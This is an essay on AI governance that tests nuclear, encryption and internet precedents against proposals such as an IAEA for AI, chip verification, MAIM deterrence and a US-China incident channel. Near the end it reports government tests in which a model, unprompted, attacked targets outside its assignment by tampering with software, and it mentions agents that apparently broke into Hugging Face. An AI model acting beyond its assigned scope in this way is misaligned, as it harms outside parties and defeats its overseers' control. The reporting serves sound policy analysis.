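In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up with the United States on nuclear weapons within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test in July 1945. Most officials had expected the American monopoly to last far longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

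Secrecy protected the Manhattan Project less well than its leaders hoped. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its findings to Soviet intelligence. The project's director, Leslie Groves, supported publishing an official account of it in August 1945, partly to justify its cost, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. The first edition mentioned an unexpected fault in the reactors that made plutonium. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, and Soviet officials noticed the deletion when they compared the two. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the historian Michael Gordin thinks Groves protected the most advanced technical details even though a general outline of the American programme was enough to save his rivals time.

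This history bears on plans to put off AI safety research until just before someone builds a very powerful system. Hatz's review, discussed in the opening chapter, reports that Ord rejects such plans in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Ord argues that key ideas would leak even under wartime security, so rival teams would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety.

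AI developers would probably have less time before rivals caught up than the Americans had with nuclear weapons. David Sacks estimated in May 2026 that Chinese models were about six months from advanced hacking abilities, and a developer with a six-month lead can't stop for a year to solve a safety problem and stay ahead. However, the Soviet Union stole knowledge that people could carry in their heads. A company can more easily guard a model's weights, which are kept in one file and can't be memorised. Secrecy may therefore protect a finished model even if it fails to protect the methods for making one.

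### Counting uranium

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from those uses to weapons. It does most of this checking under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Under this treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

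The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480, it should end the year with 1,020. If inspectors find only 1,010, the government has to account for the missing ten kilograms. Inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month if the material is in a form that a country could quickly turn into a weapon. This is difficult at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error.

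The IAEA also publishes safety standards for reactors and sends review teams to governments that invite them. Governments can mostly ignore its safety advice, so the binding rules come from national regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The agency has three larger weaknesses. It can miss sites that a government hides, as it did in Iraq, where inspectors learned the extent of a secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many countries have since given inspectors wider access. The agency also can't punish violations, only report them to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, then left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Finally, the treaty lets the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, and the agency does not limit their arsenals.

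### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. That month he and two other leaders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power. This agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but pointed out that only member states could create one, which they have not done.

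Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, objected that the world had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons could do but no comparable evidence that AI threatened human existence. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, argued that IAEA inspections depend on physical material, while AI is software that is easy to hide. Klyman and Piliero think the nuclear comparison fails because AI has no line between peaceful and military use. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but a model that helps a chemist design a medicine might also help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

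Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies that the nuclear line was never so clear. Most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where it lay, and governments settled it through long negotiations. They chose inspection methods that enough of them would accept over the most foolproof ones. Her history weakens the argument that AI regulation has to wait for a natural boundary. But nuclear negotiators could argue about something measurable, such as how far a country had enriched its uranium, whereas AI negotiators have no equally good measure of danger.

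The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seems a poor model for controlling the most advanced AI, because it was never meant to restrain the leading powers. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency that copied the IAEA closely would inspect countries such as Brazil and Belgium but not the most dangerous models. The treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles are better precedents for agreements between the leading AI powers.

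Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, every missile had an identification number, and inspectors could arrive at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads. The inspected country could cover the warheads so that inspectors could check the number without seeing the design.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker responds to the claim that an AI treaty could not be verified. He concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI projects that need thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than verification problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. Most importantly, engineers need to find secure and affordable ways to check how chips are used without exposing companies' secrets, and governments need to build a partial inspection system early, so that they can close its gaps quickly once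 they have the political will.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one such method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training. The developer would later give its training records to inspectors, who would repeat a small part of the run to check whether the records matched the snapshots. If a country secretly used 1 per cent of its declared chips for forbidden training, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip used that way. The check works only for chips the country has declared, so inspectors would also need factory and sales records to look for undeclared ones.

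Baker's conclusion depends on demanding conditions. If governments wait until they want a treaty to start the preparations, they may spend the available time inventing the inspection methods.

### Chips as fissile material

These proposals treat AI chips much as nuclear treaties treat enriched uranium and plutonium, the fissile materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. Both are physical inputs that few organisations can produce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. A government that controls a narrow part of the supply chain could decide who can train a frontier model.

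Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz describes, borrows its name and structure from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together deny chips to countries that stayed out. Critics compare such clubs to the nuclear order, in which a few countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others.

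The comparison is weakest in the idea of a fixed quantity, although that is where it looks most exact. Most legal thresholds for AI are based on the number of operations in a training run, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

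The table shows how a threefold yearly improvement would reduce the operations needed to train a model that first took 10²⁶. It is based on a three-month training run on Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 400 |

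The first project would draw about 45 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. The last would draw about half a megawatt and fit in an ordinary commercial building, and newer chips would reduce its power use further. After two years, the model would fall far below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although it would be just as dangerous.

The amount of material needed for a bomb has changed much less. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough. If AI developers become three times as efficient each year, they achieve a saving of that size in about four and a half months. Centrifuges enrich uranium with a few per cent of the electricity that older plants used, which made secret plants easier to hide, but inspectors still knew how much material to look for.

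Lowering the threshold each year would keep models of the same ability covered, but it would also regulate more and more people. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offer a better defence of the threshold in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The richest developers also benefit from better methods and can still afford the largest runs, so they will usually discover a dangerous ability first. A threshold that covers them gives everyone else some warning. If the first dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations and a criminal group can afford 10²⁵, the group could not build an equivalent until methods became a hundred times more efficient, which would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled each year.

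A leak of a model's weights would end that warning time at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under half an hour. Plutonium can't be copied, so a thief can make only as many bombs as the stolen material allows. Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. But one copy may need only a few dozen chips, far fewer than training does. Chip controls therefore work best against new training runs and large-scale use, and they need to be combined with strong protection of the weights.

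### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists doubt that rivals will agree on inspections in time and want them to deter each other instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares attack because the other could still retaliate and destroy it.

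*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence similar to nuclear mutual assured destruction. Whoever first built AI far beyond human ability, it argues, might dominate every other country, or lose control of the AI and endanger them all. A rival would therefore have reason to stop the attempt before it succeeded. It could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage of training runs and cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each government would expect this response, none would try for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that this deterrence already exists to some degree, and recommends that governments make it more stable by clarifying which actions would provoke which responses and by building data centres far from cities.

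For this kind of deterrence to work, rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project early and damage it seriously. Both sides also need a similar understanding of what would provoke an attack.

Jason Ross Arnold questioned the first condition in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Foreign spies may see a data centre without knowing what it is training, and a breakthrough in methods might not require any unusual construction. A government could miss the signs and not attack in time, or misread them and attack a harmless project. The falling number of chips in the table above makes detection harder.

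Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would delay a project for long. A developer can keep copies of its weights in many places and move its work to other data centres. The target might also retaliate, so a planner has to weigh an uncertain delay against the risk of war.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected to the parallel between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. A government following MAIM would have to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's research might become. That gives it a reason to hurry in a crisis, whereas a country that is sure it can retaliate can wait.

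Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence does not need perfect information, because a government that fears sabotage must allow for possible discovery, and a project big enough to bring dominance would involve many people and chips. They suggested drawing the line at AI that improves itself with little human involvement. They also argued that the alternatives are worse, since a country that races will provoke its rivals anyway.

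The reply on information is reasonable for very large projects. The proposed line is less convincing, because research is being automated gradually. Anthropic has struggled to apply such a threshold to its own models, to which it has full access, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less.

The period from 1945 to 1949, when America could have tried to stop the Soviet bomb by force, is a closer test of MAIM than mutual assured destruction is. Zaidi and Dafoe show that the idea of using force had respectable supporters, including several generals. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, wanted America to threaten war. America did not attack, partly because its planners didn't know where the targets were, it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and they expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe in response. Many officials also thought they had plenty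 of time. Three of these four reasons correspond to the objections to MAIM.

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but never one belonging to a country that already had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so a policy that relied on bombing either country's data centres would have no successful precedent. Cyberattacks carry less risk of escalation than bombing, and fear of them may well make governments more careful.

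### Talk of an arms race

MAIM rests on the assumption that rivals are already racing, which many politicians share. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a government programme for AI in science, with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. Hatz finds, however, that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a weapon. Faster reading of scans in Chinese hospitals, for example, doesn't make Americans less safe.

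Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous. Leaders who believe they are in a race may skip safety work and refuse to cooperate, and their rivals will do the same.

A simple example shows when this can happen. Suppose two countries can each develop AI cautiously or race. Leaving accidents aside, each gains 5 if both are cautious. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each gains 5. Each country that races also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident in which each country would lose 100, which lowers each country's average result by 10. The table gives the result for one country.

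| | The rival is cautious | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It is cautious | 5 | −20 |
| It races | 0 | −15 |

Each country does best by doing whatever the other does. With these numbers, a leader should race only if the rival is more likely than not to race. Talk of an arms race can convince each leader that the other will probably race, and each country then loses 15 instead of gaining 5. If racing added less than 5 points of risk, each would race whatever the other did, and such talk would make no difference. If it added more than 15 points, neither should race. The claim that race talk causes races therefore applies to the range between 5 and 15 points, where countries fear an accident but fear losing more.

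Scientists and politicians have overestimated rivals' nuclear programmes before. Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort to build one. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built missiles quickly to close it. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles able to reach America.

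These cases show that belief in a race can drive a government even when the rival is hardly competing, but not that today's belief in an AI race is equally mistaken. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American security official, who says that China is close enough to think it can catch up. AI companies would also compete for customers even if nobody called it a race. The lesson is to keep checking what the rival is doing, as governments did with satellites, and to change course when the evidence changes.

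### Export controls and thresholds in law

American restrictions on chip exports are the AI policy that most resembles nuclear control. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic likened such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but the comparison did not change the policy.

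On 16 November 2026, however, the US government tightened its controls on chip exports. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres there. Companies with headquarters in America are exempt. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Trump has meanwhile suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's current Blackwell chips in two or three years, when better ones exist. Plutonium doesn't become obsolete, so governments have no similar reason to relax controls on it over time.

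American chip controls also differ in purpose from nuclear export controls. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union joined a group of suppliers that restricted sales of nuclear technology to other countries. The chip controls are aimed at China, the main rival of the United States, which therefore has little reason to help enforce them. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that an equivalent agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

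European and American laws now use compute thresholds. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, as President Biden's order had, while the EU uses 10²⁵. Both laws make some provision for the erosion shown in the table. The European Commission can change its figure without a new law, and a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

It is unclear how much the nuclear comparison influenced chip controls and rules that count training operations. The American government justified the first chip controls mainly by citing China's military modernisation. Lawmakers had a practical reason to count operations, because a developer knows the number before training starts but can't yet know what the model will be able to do. The comparison may have made these choices easier to explain, but governments could have reached them without it.

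### A hotline for AI incidents

The US-China incident channel of September 2026 has a clearer Cold War precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link, which carried written messages by teleprinter so that both sides had time to translate them and think. They first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. A 1971 agreement also required each side to tell the other at once about any accident with a nuclear weapon that could lead to an explosion or war.

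China confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that chip controls were not part of the talks. Leaving them out probably helped, because neither side had to give up an advantage to agree.

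After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, both governments announced the channel. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to "AI incidents". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

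The governments also had to decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would be easier to agree on, but, like California's law, it would leave out most near misses.

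Triolo also thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents. A nuclear power owns its weapons, so it can expect to hear quickly if one goes missing, but AI systems belong to companies, which may not know what their systems have done. OpenAI took a week to conclude that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the American government would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week. Even then, the federal government might not have been the first to hear, because under California's law, incident reports go to a state office.

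Later meetings covered more topics but did not resolve the main disagreement. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that at the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi called for closer coordination against its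 risks.

Klyman and Piliero suggest building on another Cold War agreement. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies, whose ships had been harassing each other, agreed on rules for operating close together and on advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. The agreement did not limit the ships, so it stayed useful as the technology changed. An AI version could require each country to announce the start of a very large training run. That would be a bigger step than reporting accidents, because a competitor would learn of the project while it could still respond.

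A channel also needs someone to answer it. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take the American defence secretary's call. Washington and Moscow tested their line every hour, which kept operators at both ends on duty. Regular exercises with harmless AI incidents would get Washington and Beijing into the same habit, and would show early whether either side intended to use the channel.

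## Electricity, the internet and encryption

People who oppose special controls on AI compare it to electricity and the internet, which spread without anyone licensing their inventors, and to encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government tried for decades to restrict encryption, and many people think the attempt did more harm than good.

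### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will change society about as gradually as earlier inventions did. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

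Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish stages of technological change that people often treat as one. Invention produces a better method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption and diffusion come last, as people start to use the products and organisations adapt to them. A model that reads medical notes well may appear within a year, but a hospital still needs trained staff, a product that works with its records, and a decision about who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

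Their main historical example is the electric dynamo. The economic historian Paul David found that its benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Progress is also slower when mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Test results can hide this difference. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the skills lawyers use with clients.

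By some figures, however, generative AI seems to have spread faster than personal computers did. Forty per cent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent who had adopted personal computers within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, and that the number of people who have used AI doesn't measure how many hours they spend using it.

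*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. That is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect gradual effects that don't depend on the comparison with the dynamo. Those reasons are weakest for AI that does AI research, because a developer can run many experiments on its own computers without endangering patients or pedestrians.

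### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow adoption of AI doesn't protect people from criminals, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had asked whether AI is normal and concluded that its dangers set it apart even if its economic effects did not. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Resilience is close to the societal adaptation that emergency planners recommend.

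They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary tests before release score low on this scale, while a licence for every release or a ban on publishing weights scores high. They don't rule out precautions, but they want stronger justification for measures that score higher.

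Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software security. Fuzzers are programs that find flaws in other programs by feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs. They have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because a company has better access to its own software than an intruder has. When worms spread across the early internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems and paid people to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

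They also argue that restriction is brittle, because a country that relies on keeping dangerous models scarce could lose all its protection if someone finds one cheaper training method. But they admit that the American government has been poor at funding and coordinating resilience.

The two halves of their theory are also in tension. If organisations adopt AI slowly, they will adopt AI defences slowly too, while criminals can use a new model the day it becomes available to them. Suppose criminals can download a model with advanced hacking abilities six months after a developer releases the first one, and a hospital needs 18 months from that first release to install matching defences. The hospital is exposed for a year. If the developer had given defenders the model three months before anybody else, the hospital would be exposed for nine months. Short restrictions can therefore give defenders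 time to build resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the case of testing before release.

Their later writing differs more in emphasis than in substance. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, explains that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that resilience is meant for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. According to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told him in 2026 that he still expected AI's effects to take decades.

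That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the speed of progress in methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts, but they now want early warning of such progress.

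### The Clipper chip and PGP

The encryption disputes are the main evidence that controls on software backfire. Until the 1970s the American government was almost the only user of strong encryption. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, and businesses began to want it. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared losing its ability to read foreign communications. Vermeer (2024) recounts in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the government classed encryption as a munition and restricted exports of products with strong encryption.

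In the 1990s American companies could generally export only encryption products with short keys, often of 40 bits. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in 18 minutes, but would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key. Netscape therefore offered a strong version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message encrypted by the 40-bit version in eight days, using spare time on ordinary computers.

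In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so people abroad could buy later editions, scan the pages and rebuild the program.

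In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two government agencies each kept half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip, and a receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, or 42 minutes on the device he tested. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the police could not use the random block to identify the chip and decrypt the call. Few people bought Clipper telephones anyway, and foreigners had little reason to want one whose calls American officials could decrypt.

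In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Legislators and courts also pressed the government, and in January 2000 it lifted most of its rules on exporting encryption.

The weak keys were still causing trouble in 2015, when researchers found that many websites supported the old export-grade encryption and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using it. Vermeer adds that the export rules cost American companies sales, slowed the use of encryption at home and damaged trust in the NSA.

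However, Vermeer thinks the controls very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption worldwide, although determined users still got it. So the popular lesson that software controls fail is too strong. The controls gave the NSA more time but left ordinary users with weaker security. Vermeer also describes an earlier success, when the NSA began discussing its concerns openly with academics in 1979 and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of cryptography research. Relations broke down later, as commercial demand grew and companies felt excluded from the decisions.

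### Publishing a model's weights

Opponents of limits on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often cite this history. Like PGP, a published model is a file that no government can recall. American courts might protect it as speech, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment covers encryption source code. Courts have not settled whether it also covers weights, which nobody can read as an argument or an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think open models trail the best closed ones by months at most, so a ban would have to be very intrusive to achieve much. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg urged the American government to lower barriers to open models as Meta released one called Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times.

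The comparison with encryption is weaker when it comes to how the software is made. One programmer could write PGP from published research, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a government knows where to look for the next one. The comparison is also weaker when it comes to what the software does. Encryption mostly protects its users, though police can intercept less, whereas a hacking agent can break into a hospital's computer network by itself.

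The encryption precedent is therefore strongest against rules that take useful defensive tools away from the public. Keeping hacking abilities out of every open model might have this effect, since small organisations could use those abilities to find flaws in their own systems. Banning the publication of a model that can help design a pathogen would weaken very few people's defences. However, a foreign developer might still publish one, and Vermeer warns against any policy that depends mainly on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

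### Light rules for the early internet

The internet is the more favourable precedent for people who want governments to hold back. The American government paid for much of the early research, was an important first customer and let the engineers make the design decisions. In 1995 it handed the main network to private companies. Volunteers in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force still write the technical standards, which anyone may read and comment on. A 1997 White House policy paper said the private sector should lead electronic commerce and governments should avoid undue restrictions. American companies went on to dominate the industry.

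The light rules for the internet included a special exemption from ordinary liability law. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, because it moderated its message boards and so resembled a publisher. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most such lawsuits. Because internet companies grew under this exemption, their history is a poor precedent for people who say that existing law is enough for AI.

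Critics see the same decades as a warning. At the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Sam Altman suggested an international AI agency, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and had to act on AI before the threats became real. Vermeer describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma, after the scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but people can't foresee its effects then, and by the time they understand them it is hard to change. For example, a different early design for the internet's address system might have made censorship harder.

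The critics' case is stronger for some harms than others. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts, some two decades after Facebook's launch. Waiting did harm, but a later parliament could still change course, which would not be possible with an engineered pandemic. The internet's designers also had an excuse that AI developers lack. Vermeer notes that the internet's risks to safety and national security were largely unforeseen at the start, whereas people have warned about AI from its beginnings.

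### When each precedent applies

Vermeer compares AI with the internet, encryption, nuclear technology and genetic engineering, and picks out characteristics that affected how well governments could control each one.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
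| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer then describes three possible futures. If AI poses grave risks, requires great resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, controls like those on nuclear technology may work, provided that governments agree on the danger. If the risks are minimal, governments can leave standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he advises against aggressive controls like those on encryption. He would prefer that AI researchers and trusted public institutions agree on limits, as happened with genetic engineering, but he concedes that they might fail to agree.

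Present-day AI fits all three descriptions. Training a frontier model resembles the first case, because it takes many specialised chips. A chatbot that answers questions about train times fits the second, and a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded fits the third. The boundaries also move as training becomes more efficient. A government could reasonably control large training runs now while preparing for when that stops working.

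### What happened in 2026

The prediction of slow economic change has been the most accurate so far. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that gap if people still have to review, test and approve the code.

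These figures can't settle the argument, because someone who expects a sudden transformation in 2029 would also expect modest numbers in 2026. Not every effect has been slow, either. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

The evidence on automated research is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers by frontier agents, which supports their view that AI does much worse on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. But the experiment covered only two research projects. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent checking, but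 if they are roughly right, the change is hard to call gradual.

Tests of AI models' hacking abilities are relevant to a separate prediction, that defenders can keep up with attackers. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on an early version of OpenAI's Astra, with the company's protections against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model, without being asked, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The results show that attackers may soon have a much stronger tool, but not whether they will gain more than defenders, who can use the same abilities to find flaws first.

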